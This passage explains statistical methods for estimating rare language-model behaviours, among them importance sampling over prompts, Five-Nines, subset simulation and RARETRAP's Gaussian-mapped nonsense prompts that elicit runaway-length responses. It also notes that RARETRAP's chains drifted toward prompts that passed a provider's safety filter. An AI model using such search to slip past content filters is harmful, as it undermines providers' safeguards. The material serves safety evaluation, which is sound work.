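The detour through π also makes the estimate more precise. With 1,000 independent draws from π, its standard error would be 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.69 for 1,000 draws from p, so direct Monte Carlo would need about five times as many draws. (The visits of a real chain are correlated, which uses up some or all of this gain.)

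Suppose the chain gets stuck and visits only prompts 3 and 4. The same formula gives 22.6/(67.7 + 22.6) = 25%. This is the correct probability of prompt 4 within that pair, but the two missing prompts make up 80% of the reference distribution, and the evaluator can't tell this from the calculation.

The error comes from the denominator. If the evaluator could calculate q(x) exactly, they could use the first formula, which adds up only the prompts that show the behaviour, so missing prompts 1 and 2 would not cause an error. The self-normalised formula also needs samples of the harmless prompts, which a score-seeking chain is designed to avoid.

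### Wu and Hilton's benchmark

Wu and Hilton, working at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, formalised the problem of estimating such small probabilities for language models. Their paper, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, presents the work as a possible way to reduce the worst-case behaviour of AI systems. The standard approach is adversarial training, in which developers search for an input that makes the model behave badly and then train on it. Wu and Hilton propose estimating the total probability of such inputs instead.

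The test case is much simpler than any real failure. A program draws a random prompt, the model picks its most probable next token, and the task is to estimate how often that token is a particular target. The experiments use transformers (the standard design for language models) with 1, 2 and 4 layers, trained on web text and computer code.

Besides hexadecimal strings, English and the "A for _" template, the eight prompt distributions include several arrangements of tokens from Python code, words in capital letters and Spanish. In all eight, the tokens are independent of one another. For each combination of model and distribution, Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens with true rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000.

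The true rates come from 4.3 billion (2³²) direct draws, while each estimation method was limited to roughly 65,536 (2¹⁶) model calls. With that many calls, direct Monte Carlo would produce no cases about half the time even for the most common targets, and 94% of the time for a target with a rate of 1 in a million.

### Two ways to find the rare prompts

The behaviour score s(x) is the target token's logit. A model computes a logit for each token, then converts the logits into probabilities. Wu and Hilton compare two importance samplers that favour prompts that give the target token a high logit.

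One method keeps the tokens independent but changes their probabilities. At position i, it draws token v with probability proportional to pᵢ(v) · exp(gᵢ(v)/T), where gᵢ(v) estimates how much v raises the score on average. The estimate comes from gradients, which measure how the score responds to small changes in the input. Since the tokens are independent, q(x) is the product of their probabilities, and the evaluator can calculate every weight exactly.

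This sampler cannot represent dependencies between tokens at different positions. Suppose a target token appears only when two positions hold the same token, and each position has 100 equally likely tokens. An independent distribution can't favour all the matching pairs at once. It can concentrate on one pair and rarely sample the other 99, or stay uniform and match only 1% of the time.

Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling avoids this restriction by scoring whole prompts. It goes like this:

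1. Start 32 chains in parallel from random prompts.
2. In each chain, choose a random position and compute the gradient of the score there. One gradient computation gives an estimated score change for every possible replacement.
3. Draw a replacement in proportion to its reference probability times exp(estimated change/T).
4. Run the model on the new prompt, compute the gradient again to get the probability of the reverse proposal, and accept or reject by the full Metropolis–Hastings rule.
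5. Discard the burn-in period and apply the self-normalised formula to the remaining prompts.

Replacing a token is a large change, so the gradients predict score changes imperfectly, and the acceptance test must correct for the errors by rejecting some proposals. If the predictions were perfect, this would be Gibbs sampling and the chain would accept every proposal. The number of steps is also limited, since 65,536 calls shared among 32 chains allow only about 2,000 steps each.

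The last line of the paper's pseudocode appears to invert the weight, which would count high-scoring prompts more instead of less. A reimplementation should therefore use the formula in the paper's text.

### The harmonic-mean normaliser

Step 5 estimates Z as N / Σ exp(−sᵢ/T), which is the harmonic mean of exp(s/T) over the visited prompts. Prompts with low scores affect this estimate most because they have the largest weights, but the chain visits them least. If the chain misses them, the estimates of Z and the rate are both too high. The 25% in the four-prompt example is an extreme case of this error.

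Suppose the scores of prompts drawn from p are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Tilting then raises the average score by σ/T standard deviations and leaves the spread unchanged. Suppose also that the behaviour is present whenever the score reaches this new average. The table shows how quickly the problem grows, giving the number of independent draws needed for a relative error of 10%.

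| Rise in average score | Rate of the behaviour under p | Direct draws | Tilted draws if Z is known | Tilted draws to estimate Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 530 | 150 | 170 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4,300 | 230 | 5,400 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 74,000 | 340 | 810,000 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 3.2 million | 450 | 890 million |

When Z is known, tilting is much more efficient than direct Monte Carlo, as in the textbook example of Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas. When Z is estimated with a harmonic mean, the advantage is gone by the second row, and by the fourth row tilting takes almost 300 times as much computation as direct Monte Carlo.

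Wu and Hilton reply that the weakness mattered little in practice, which is plausible for their benchmark. A milder tilt limits the error in Z, and a rate that is wrong by a factor of two is still useful when the true rates span a factor of 10,000. They also fitted each method's estimates to known answers before scoring them, which would hide a consistent bias. These reasons would not be enough for an evaluator who wants a rate to within 10%.

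Using samples from several temperatures gives a better estimate of the normalising constant. Dorman and colleagues, whose chains run over responses instead of prompts, pool samples from different tilts with the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, a method from physics that estimates all the normalising constants together. This method works because neighbouring distributions overlap. In the example, taking four steps of one standard deviation each would reduce the draws needed to estimate the last Z to within 10% from 890 million to about 2,700 in total, even if each step used only the samples from the level before it.

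### Results and limits

Wu and Hilton score an estimate P̂ of a true rate P by the Itakura–Saito loss,

P/P̂ − ln(P/P̂) − 1.

The loss is 0 for a perfect estimate and is larger for an underestimate than for an overestimate by the same factor. It is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The table gives the average losses for the 4-layer model, along with the constant error that would produce each one.

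| Method | Average loss | Same loss if always too high by | Same loss if always too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling | 1.48 | 11 times | 3.8 times |
| Independent-token importance sampling | 1.92 | 18 times | 4.4 times |
| Best method using activations | 2.16 | 23 times | 4.7 times |
| A constant | 2.62 | 36 times | 5.3 times |

The constant is the same guess for every target token, so any useful method should beat it. Metropolis–Hastings beat it by a clear margin, but a loss of 1.48 still means typical errors are large. The estimates can help rank target tokens by rarity, but they are much too rough to certify that a rate is below some limit.

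The best activation method records the model's internal activations on ordinary prompts instead of searching for prompts. It splits each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then recombines the parts from different prompts. This turns n prompts into n² artificial activations, some of which may produce a token that none of the n prompts did. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out that this treats the two parts as independent when they may not be. The method's estimates for rare tokens tend to be too high, but it avoids the zero estimates that the importance samplers often give for the rarest tokens.

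The ranking of the two importance samplers reversed on the 1-layer model, where the independent-token method did better. This is probably because tokens interact less in a shallow model, so treating them as independent loses little accuracy and gives exact weights. There was also a weak result on the Spanish distribution that doesn't show in the averages. A sampler that works well for one model and one kind of prompt may therefore not work well for others.

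The true rates are also uncertain, with a relative standard error of about 48% at a rate of 1 in a billion. This error is too small to explain the differences between methods, but it accounts for part of the loss on the rarest tokens.

The benchmark's more serious limits are that its prompts are unnatural and its models are far smaller than those in use. A single output token is also a much simpler event than deception or a wrong diagnosis, which can take many tokens to express. The study shows that a Markov chain over prompts, combined with reweighting, can estimate some rates that direct sampling can't, but it gives no rate for any behaviour that users would care about.

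### Larger models and longer texts

In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs* (AAAI workshop, 2026), Cao, Betancourt and colleagues try to speed up the method and also test it on a slightly larger model. They add a low-compute screen before each run of the target model. The screen uses gradients to predict each candidate's score and discards most of the unpromising candidates.

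Such a screen, known as delayed acceptance, preserves the sampling target only if the second test corrects for the first. Suppose proposals are symmetric and the screen predicts that a candidate has a tenth of the current prompt's weight, so it lets the candidate through 10% of the time. Running the target model then gives a true ratio of 0.3. The second test accepts with probability min(1, 0.3/0.1) = 1, so the overall chance of acceptance is 10%. For the reverse move, the screen always lets the candidate through, and the second test accepts with probability 0.1/0.3, or 33%. The ratio of the two overall chances is 0.3, as detailed balance requires. The chain moves less often than it would without the screen, but it runs the target model on fewer candidates that are likely to be rejected.

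On the 1-layer model, the screen cut running time by 16.4% with comparable accuracy, and it also saved some time on the 2-layer and 4-layer models. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, both the original and the faster method gave estimates far from the true rates. Cao and colleagues suspect that with 2¹⁶ calls and rates near 1 in a billion, the effective sample sizes are tiny and the chain rarely reaches the prompts that matter. If so, the 16% saving matters little, and the method needs better mixing or far more calls before it can be used on current models.

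Long texts cause another problem for samplers whose weights are products over tokens. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that small discrepancies at each token accumulate, making the weights vary wildly. Suppose each token's ratio p/q averages 1 and its square averages 1.05, a modest spread. For 200 independent tokens, the average square of the whole weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. For a quantity unrelated to the tilt, 17,000 weighted draws would carry about as much information as one direct draw. A good sampler for a rare behaviour does better because its weights vary less among texts that show the behaviour, but the estimate may be unreliable whenever a few weights dominate.

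The same mathematics applies to sampling responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) holds the user's query fixed and draws responses from altered versions of the target model that produce harmful answers more readily. It then reweights the responses to reflect the original model's distribution. The original and altered models all supply exact token probabilities, so the method doesn't need the harmonic mean. The result is the elicitation probability of one query rather than a rate across users.

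### Five-Nines: learning where a model fails

The most practical results so far come from restricting the prompts instead of enlarging the search. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, ask how often models fail on school mathematics problems that they almost always solve. ("Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000.)

The test questions come from nine problems in the GSM8K benchmark. Each problem becomes a template with independent slots for names, objects and numbers, and about 100,000 versions are generated from each template. The reference distribution gives every version the same probability. A model answers each question K times and fails if the majority answer is wrong or there is a tie.

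The failures were highly concentrated in particular values of the templates' variables. In a template about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The model would work out that there were 84 golf balls, then calculate 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In a recipe template, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures occurred when the ratio included a single cup of water, which led the model to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily. In a third template, one value of an area accounted for 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures.

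The program learns such patterns by the cross-entropy method:

1. Begin with equal probabilities for all values in each slot.
2. Draw a batch of questions from the current distribution q, run the model and keep the failures.
3. Weight each failure by p/q, and calculate the weighted share of failures for every value of every slot.
4. Move the slot probabilities a tenth of the way towards these shares.
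5. Repeat for ten rounds, then mix the result with the original distribution and use the mixture for importance sampling.

Suppose a slot has 20 values and one of them accounts for 80% of the failures. The probability of sampling that value starts at 5%, rises to 12.5% after one round and reaches about 54% after ten. Sampling the value more often produces more failures with it. The weights in the third step correct for this, so the extra failures don't raise its probability further.

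The final mixture is a safeguard because, if a share λ of the draws comes from p, no weight can exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, a group of failures that the program missed still gets at least a tenth of the share of draws it would get under p, and the estimate needs at most about ten times as many draws as direct Monte Carlo. Chains of the kind Wu and Hilton use don't have this guarantee.

### How much Five-Nines saves

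Most of the estimates had relative standard errors of around 1%, making them far more precise than any in Wu and Hilton's benchmark. On the template about a fish and its remoras, with 16 answers per question, the failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, low enough that an ordinary test would show all three models as practically perfect.

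The saving over direct Monte Carlo was more than twofold in most cases and 156-fold in the best case, for Gemini on the template with the area. The 156-fold saving required 16 answers per question. With eight answers the saving was about threefold, and with four there was hardly any. On another template, where Gemini failed on 2.6% of questions and the failures were more evenly spread, importance sampling gave almost no benefit even with 16 answers.

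The dependence on K has a mathematical explanation. Kim and colleagues aim for a distribution proportional to p(x) · f(x), which they describe as minimising the variance. This is true if each question either always fails or never fails. When outcomes are random, the variance depends on Σ p(x)² · f(x)/q(x), and the best q(x) is proportional to p(x) · √f(x).

Sampling in proportion to p · √f instead of p · f can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. Suppose one value appears in 10% of questions and leads to failure 1% of the time, while the other questions fail 0.01% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.109%. Sampling in proportion to p · f puts 92% of the draws on that value and needs as many draws as direct Monte Carlo. Sampling in proportion to p · √f puts 53% of the draws there and needs only a third as many. Majority voting over many answers pushes f towards 0 or 1, where the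 two rules agree. But voting also changes the behaviour being measured, since most users ask a question only once.

The reported savings in model runs are somewhat optimistic. Kim and colleagues count each question as one inference, even though a vote over 16 answers takes 16 runs. They also choose the best combination of settings afterwards, and include only estimates whose 99% confidence intervals contained the true rate in 98% to 100% of repeated trials. An evaluator who doesn't know the true rate couldn't make that selection.

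The experiments also required a full test. To simulate repeated trials with little computation, Kim and colleagues stored 16 to 40 answers to every version of every question and drew from this store. With such a store, the failure rate can be calculated directly. The experiments are therefore a good check of the method against known failure rates, but the real savings in computation would come with templates that have too many versions to run.

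Most of the measured failure rates lay between 0.03% and 2.6%, well above the 0.001% allowed by 99.999% reliability. Some combinations of model and template produced no failures in a million draws, which shows only that the rate is probably below 0.0005%. The cross-entropy method can't help there, because it learns only from failures. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, ten rounds of 1,000 questions have a 90% chance of containing no failures, in which case the program would finish with the equal probabilities it started with. To make progress before the first failure, it would need a behaviour score that distinguishes near failures from clear successes.

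## Estimating very rare behaviour in stages

If a behaviour score distinguishes near failures from clear successes, an evaluator can work towards a rare behaviour in stages, even when the first thousand prompts contain no case of it. The usual method is subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced in 2001 to estimate small failure probabilities in engineering. Applied to prompts, it goes like this:

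1. Draw 1,000 prompts independently from the reference distribution, run the target model on each and score the responses.
2. Rank the prompts by score and keep the top tenth. The lowest score among them becomes the threshold.
3. Start a Markov chain from each of the 100 kept prompts and run the chains until there are 1,000 prompts again. The chains sample the reference distribution truncated at the threshold, so they reject every candidate that scores below it.
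4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the prompts show the behaviour.
5. Multiply 0.1 for each threshold by the share of prompts in the final stage that show the behaviour.

The multiplication works because each condition includes the next. A response that scores at least 300 also scores at least 200 and at least 100, so

P(s ≥ 300) = P(s ≥ 100) · P(s ≥ 200 given s ≥ 100) · P(s ≥ 300 given s ≥ 200).

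A rate of 1 in 10,000 can be written as the product of four probabilities of one tenth, and 1,000 prompts are enough to estimate each one. Each stage measures its normalising constant as a simple proportion, so the method doesn't need a harmonic mean, which can be unreliable.

The chains need no burn-in because the kept prompts already follow the truncated distribution. But the chains do need to mix. If they hardly move, the new set of 1,000 prompts contains little more information than the 100 that started the chains. The table shows the effect of mixing by comparing the case where all 1,000 prompts in a stage are independent with the case where the ten prompts from each chain count as only one independent draw.

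| Rate | Calls in stages | Relative error, independent prompts | Direct calls for that error | Relative error, one draw per chain | Direct calls for that error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,900 | 13% | 5,500 | 31% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,700 | 19% | 280,000 | 53% | 36,000 |
| 1 in a million | 5,500 | 23% | 19 million | 68% | 2.2 million |

Subset simulation could be worse than direct sampling when the behaviour has a probability of 1 in 100, but when the probability is 1 in a million, it needs several hundred times fewer samples, even with poor mixing.

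Adaptive multilevel splitting is a closely related method. It refills the population by copying the survivors, then runs a Markov chain on the copies to make them differ. Stefan Webb and co-authors applied it to image classifiers in 2019, using small random changes to the images. Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts as images can, and a single new token may turn a very long response into a short one.

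### RARETRAP: prompts from a Gaussian

Eshra and colleagues get around this in RARETRAP, which they presented in September 2026, by running the chain in a continuous space and converting each position into a prompt. A second language model, the surrogate, supplies the embeddings for the conversion:

1. Draw a vector z of 200 independent numbers from the standard normal distribution.
2. For each of 40 token slots, calculate the point μ + C^½ · Q · R · z in the surrogate's embedding space. Here μ and C are the mean and covariance of the surrogate's token embeddings, Q places the 200 dimensions in that larger space, and R is a rotation specific to the slot.
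3. Fill each slot with the token whose embedding is nearest to its point.
4. Convert the 40 tokens to text and send it to the target model.

The program draws Q and the rotations at random once, then keeps them fixed. A rotation leaves a standard normal distribution unchanged, so every slot has the same token probabilities. The slots depend on one another because they share z.

The conversion lets Metropolis–Hastings run without computing the probability of each prompt. That probability is the total Gaussian probability of all the vectors that lead to the prompt, which would be very hard to compute. The chain's state is z, whose density has a simple formula. The method uses only the target model's responses, so it also works on closed models.

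To propose a move, the program goes through the 200 numbers one at a time. It adds a random amount between −w and w to each and accepts the change from z to z' with probability min(1, exp(−(z'² − z²)/2)). It then converts the whole vector to a prompt and calls the target model once. The chain moves only if the response reaches the current threshold.

With 200 dimensions, the program has to test each number separately. If w = 1 and it tested all 200 changes together, they would lower the log density by about 33 on average, and the chain would almost never move. The program adjusts w only between stages, so the proposal distribution stays fixed while the chains run.

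### Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 20,000 tokens

The most instructive result is for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, where the behaviour is a response of at least 20,000 tokens:

| Stage | Total calls so far | Result | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | A tenth of responses reach 878 tokens | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1,900 | A tenth of those reach 1,719 tokens | 0.01 |
| 3 | 2,800 | A tenth of those reach 8,118 tokens | 0.001 |
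| 4 | 3,700 | 33.5% of those reach 20,000 tokens | 0.000335 |

Each later stage needs 900 new calls because it keeps 100 prompts from the previous stage. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 3.35 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 3,000.

With the same 3,700 calls, direct sampling would find about 1.2 cases on average and would have a 29% chance of finding none. The staged estimate has a relative error of 17% or 46%, depending on which of the two assumptions in the first table is used. Direct sampling would need roughly 100,000 calls to match the 17% error and 14,000 to match the 46% error.

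The estimate for GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting was 1.31%, from 1,900 calls and one intermediate threshold of 3,706 tokens. Direct sampling would have done about as well, since 1,900 draws would contain around 25 cases. In nearly all the GPT-5.4 responses that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used the entire budget, so the user would have received no text.

### The spread across open models

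Eshra and colleagues also tested ten open models. For eight of them, they used two surrogates: the target model itself and Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. The table gives the estimated share of prompts that lead to at least 20,000 tokens.

| Target model | Itself as surrogate | Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 38.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% |
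| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 35.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

With the Qwen3-0.6B surrogate, the two newer models, Qwen3.8-27B and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, had rates of 7.2% and 0.13%, the second being the lowest of all ten models. All ten were tested on the same prompt distribution with this surrogate, so their rates can be meaningfully compared for those prompts.

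Many of these rates are far too high to need estimating in stages. In 16 of the 40 combinations of model, surrogate and behaviour, the first 200 prompts contained at least 20 cases of the behaviour, so the program stopped there and estimated the rate directly.

When the program continued, later stages produced longer samples, as intended. For OLMo-3-7B with itself as surrogate, the median length was 69 tokens in the first stage, 651 in the second and 4,159 in the third. Direct sampling with the same number of calls gave a median of 66 tokens.

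The best evidence that the estimates are right is a comparison with direct sampling in four configurations, two for length and two for repetition. Eshra and colleagues ran RARETRAP five times in each. In all four, the average of the five estimates fell within the 95% confidence interval of the direct estimate, as did most of the individual estimates.

### What the prompts look like

The prompts are short strings of characters from many scripts and contain no recognisable request. One response from Nemotron-3.5-Lightning describes its prompt as a mixture of a musical symbol, Tibetan, Canadian Aboriginal syllabics, Manchu, Arabic or Persian, Javanese and Korean.

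The geometry of the map probably contributes to this. With 200 dimensions and an embedding space of 4,096, a slot's point has an average squared distance from the centre about 5% as large as that of real tokens. The nearest tokens may therefore be an unusual selection from near the centre.

The long responses take several forms, and the appendix shows selected examples. DeepSeek's model generated "I'm confused" and a resolution to stop, then continued for about 18,000 tokens. Qwen3.5-9B generated repeated checks on whether to mention something else it could write, covering more than 370 items, from stories and poems to dragons and death. OLMo-3-7B's response ended in an unbroken run of lion emoji.

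Repetitive responses aren't always long. GPT-OSS-20B crossed the repetition threshold in a 636-token response that ended with a sensible request for clarification. The final answer can look normal even when the reasoning before it contains thousands of repeated tokens.

### How far to trust the estimates

These rates are for nonsense prompts, and they depend heavily on the surrogate and the map. Changing the surrogate for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 lowered the estimate from 0.545 to 0.0093, a factor of 59. When Eshra and colleagues kept the surrogate but replaced the map with a plain random projection, the model's median response length fell from the limit of 20,003 tokens to 592. Each change defines a new reference distribution, so these differences don't indicate an error in the sampler. A developer could still use the method to compare two versions of a model, provided the map stays the same.

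Random error is harder to judge because the main results have no error bars, but some supplementary results help. With the Qwen3-0.6B surrogate, the estimate for Qwen3-14B was 0.39% at a threshold of 20,000 tokens and 0.76% at 32,768. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, it was 0.93% at 20,000 and 1.5% at 100,000. A true rate can't rise with the threshold, so at least one estimate in each pair must be wrong, unless the program drew new random matrices. For Qwen3-14B, such a gap would be very unlikely if the samples were independent but unremarkable if each chain counted as only one draw, so the higher error figures above are probably more realistic.

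Tied scores bias the estimate downward, because the method multiplies by 0.1 at each threshold even if more than a tenth of the prompts reach it. If 15% reach it because many responses have the same length, the estimate comes out a third too low. In an extreme case, a run on Qwen3-14B with a 100-dimensional z produced a threshold of 275 tokens twice in a row. Every prompt in the second of those stages had already reached 275, so the correct factor was 1 instead of 0.1. The paper gives no estimate for that run. Multiplying by the actual share at each threshold would remove this bias, but the ties would still be a sign that the chains had stalled.

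The chains can also miss a whole region. Suppose half of the runaway prompts have neighbours that produce moderately long responses, while the other half have neighbours that produce very short ones. The first threshold cuts off the second group, and unless one of its members is among the first 1,000 prompts, the chains will probably never find it. The estimate would then be half the true rate, and repeated runs would give similar estimates.

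Only direct sampling can expose such an error, so estimates much deeper than the four comparisons remain unvalidated.

Providers' safety filters complicate the estimates for closed models. The filter blocked 73% of the reference prompts sent to Sonnet, and about 30% by the fourth stage, as the chains moved towards prompts that passed. If blocked prompts can't produce long responses, the rate among prompts that reached the model was about 3.35 × 10⁻⁴/0.27, or 0.12%. This correction narrows the gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet from a factor of 39 to about 11, assuming that nothing blocked GPT-5.4's prompts. Evaluators should say whether the rate they report is for all prompts or only for those that reached the model.

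### What the chain samples when responses are random

The open models used greedy decoding, so z completely determined the response. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 used the provider's default random sampling, so the same prompt can produce 500 tokens on one call and 20,000 on the next.

The method still works if the program keeps each response until the chain moves, because it is then a case of pseudo-marginal sampling with one response per prompt. The chain visits each prompt in proportion to its reference probability times its chance of reaching the threshold. Suppose prompts A and B have the same reference probability. If A always reaches the threshold and B reaches it on 10% of calls, the chain visits A ten times as often as B.

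The Sonnet figure is therefore the probability that a random response to a random prompt reaches 20,000 tokens. It could mean that 0.0335% of prompts always produce a response that long, or that 3.35% of prompts do so once in 100 calls. Sending each prompt from the final stage several more times would help distinguish the two. Many of these prompts would probably get shorter responses the second time, because they were selected partly by chance.

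### Moving the chain into the model's activations

A chain can move through the target model's internal activations instead of its prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, by Parulekar and Liu (July 2026), does this for the single-token benchmark of Wu and Hilton.

Estimating in stages is meant to avoid the zero estimates that prompt search often gives for rare tokens. An importance sampler adds up the weights of the prompts that trigger the target token, so it returns zero if it finds none. This can happen even when the estimator is right on average. For example, a sampler that finds a trigger in only one run out of 100 could return zero 99 times and a value 100 times too high once.

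Parulekar and Liu record activations from ordinary prompts at the last layer, just before the model converts them into logits. They transform the activations so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then fit a Student-t distribution to each coordinate. This distribution gives extreme values more probability than a Gaussian does. In their tuning runs, Gaussian versions typically had about five times the loss of Student-t versions.

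The score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the event occurs when the score reaches zero. Multilevel splitting raises the threshold in stages. The proposals follow the gradient of the fitted distribution, with random noise added, and the chain rejects any proposal that scores below the current threshold. The score is continuous, so the chain can approach the event gradually. Each step of the chain takes little compute because the score depends only on the model's final step.

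The chain samples from the fitted distribution, not from the activations that real prompts produce, so it may visit activations that no prompt can cause, and it gives the evaluator no prompt to inspect. The fit also treats the uncorrelated coordinates as independent, which they may not be. Parulekar and Liu trace some severe underestimates, especially for hexadecimal prompts, to a poor fit in the tails.

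### How the cost of underestimation changes the ranking

Zero estimates also cause trouble for evaluation. The Itakura–Saito loss that Wu and Hilton used is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted the estimates using the true rates, which an evaluator wouldn't have in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite. For a true rate P and an estimate P̂ it is

P^(α−2) · ∫ (t − P) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from P to P̂.

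The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero, and α sets how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. With ε = 0, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, while α = 1.5 penalises both directions equally:

| Estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 30 times too high | 7.3 | 2.4 |

Suppose one method's estimates are 10 times too high half the time and 10 times too low the other half, while a second method's estimates are always 30 times too high. At α = 1.5, the first method has an average loss of 3.0, lower than the second method's 7.3. The order reverses at α = 2, where the second method's average loss is 2.4 and the first's is 4.1, even though the second method's estimates are never within a factor of 10 of the true value.

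The real comparison shows a similar reversal. At α = 1.5, the new method outperformed all earlier methods on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and roughly matched Wu and Hilton's activation method on the 2-layer model. At α = 2, Wu and Hilton's method performed best because it tends to overestimate. An auditor who fears missing a catastrophic failure may prefer it, but should treat its estimates as cautious rather than accurate.

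The loss for an estimate of zero depends strongly on ε. With the ε that Parulekar and Liu use at α = 1.5, the loss is about 30 when the true rate is 1 in a billion and about 3,400 when it is 1 in 100,000. A few zeros on the less rare tokens could therefore make up most of a method's average loss, so the number of zeros is worth reporting separately.

### Rare responses to a fixed prompt

Other methods hold the prompt fixed and estimate its elicitation probability by looking for rare responses. This suits a developer who already knows which request is dangerous. To get a rate across users, the developer would have to repeat the estimate for many prompts and average the results.

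Dorman and colleagues, who presented their work at the ICML conference in July 2026, use a technique from physics called transition path sampling, in which each proposal gives the current response a new ending. Their main score is the automated readability index, which estimates the reading age a text requires:

4.71 · (characters per word) + 0.5 · (words per sentence) − 21.43.

In an example from Dorman and colleagues' conference slides, the chain rejects a proposed change. The current text, which describes the sky as "blue, radiant and dazzling", scores 2.26. A proposed ending replaces "dazzling" with "cloudy" and scores 0.91. With a mild bias towards difficult text, the acceptance probability is 0.87. The random number is 0.94, which is above that probability, so the chain keeps "dazzling".

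The experiment used an opening about an animal in a forest and a model with 8 million parameters trained on children's stories. Dorman and colleagues raised the bias through ten levels, once towards difficult text and once towards easy text. They ran ten chains for 40,000 steps at each level, producing about 8 million responses in total. They then pooled the responses from all levels with 200,000 unbiased ones to reconstruct the model's ordinary distribution.

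For comparison, they drew 4.2 million responses directly, which took about as many generated tokens as path sampling. Direct sampling left many parts of the tails empty, while path sampling covered them and gave much narrower relative confidence intervals there. Path sampling also did better for nearly all the other opening texts they tried, but in one case direct sampling reached further into one of the tails.

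Dorman and colleagues put the gain at 10⁸ because they estimated probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴ from about 10⁶ samples. They appear to have divided 10¹⁴ by 10⁶, but using the 8 million responses in the paper would give a gain closer to 10⁷. Neither figure compares the two methods at equal accuracy. The rarest estimates also depended on chain length, so they are better read as orders of magnitude.

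The hardest texts were repetitive nonsense. In one, the name of the rhinoceros's friend becomes the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times. The model gave such texts fairly high probabilities, although nothing like them appears in its training data. This suggested a filter that needs little compute, since a program can count repeated tokens while the model is still writing.

The method works poorly with a yes-or-no score because there are no intermediate values for the bias to move through. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a graded proxy, such as a count of words that often occur in unsafe text. Subset simulation also needs a graded score, because if 999 of the first 1,000 prompts score 0 and one scores 1, there is no useful intermediate threshold.

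### Weighted ensembles

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many responses in parallel and pause at regular checkpoints to sort the unfinished texts into groups. They copy texts in the sparse groups and drop some from the crowded ones, while keeping each group's total weight the same.

Suppose there are 100 unfinished stories, each with a weight of 0.01, and 99 are harmless while one is turning nasty. After resampling, there are 50 harmless stories with a weight of 0.0198 each and 50 nasty ones with a weight of 0.0002 each. At the end, the program estimates how often the behaviour occurs by adding up the weights of the responses that show it. The estimate is right on average however the program forms the groups, because every token comes from the original model and copying preserves each group's total weight.

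Poorly chosen groups can make the method less efficient than direct sampling. In one test, a model with 33 million parameters continued a story about a girl and a cabinet, and produced toxic text at a rate of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The best version of the method was 2.16 times as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping the texts by toxicity score alone was 0.38 times as efficient, so it would need about 2.6 times as many samples as direct sampling. The first few words of a story are a poor guide to whether it will become toxic, so the best version grouped texts by the model's internal activations early on and by toxicity score later.

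Even for the best version, estimates from single runs of 14,336 samples had a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is larger than the rate being estimated. The reference value has a relative error of about 28%, because it comes from about a million direct samples that contained around 13 cases. The small differences in how closely the methods' averages match this value are therefore not informative.

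The samples remain useful if the evaluator later changes the definition of the behaviour. In another test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after the run, which raised the reference rate from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The versions that grouped early texts by activations estimated the new rate to within about 2% using the old samples. Two methods that had steered the model towards the original behaviour underestimated it by roughly 60%, because they had seldom produced the milder responses that now counted.

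## What the results support about behaviour in use

Each rate so far applies to one target model, one reference distribution and one way of scoring responses. Real users send other prompts and scorers make mistakes, so a set of samples can settle one claim about a model but be useless for another. The table lists six claims, roughly in order of how much evidence they need.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
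|---|---|
| The behaviour exists | One response that a person has checked, with the prompt and settings that produced it |
| It is sensitive to wording near a seed | Repeated responses to several wordings, and a difference larger than chance produces |
| It has a given rate under the reference distribution | Independent draws, or a chain that has passed its checks, with an error estimate |
| One model shows it less than another | Rates for both models with the same distribution, scorer and settings |
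| It is absent | Many draws without a case, and a reason to think the method would have found one |
| It has a given rate in deployment | A sample of real prompts, or a limit on how far real use departs from the reference |

### Existence, sensitivity and comparison

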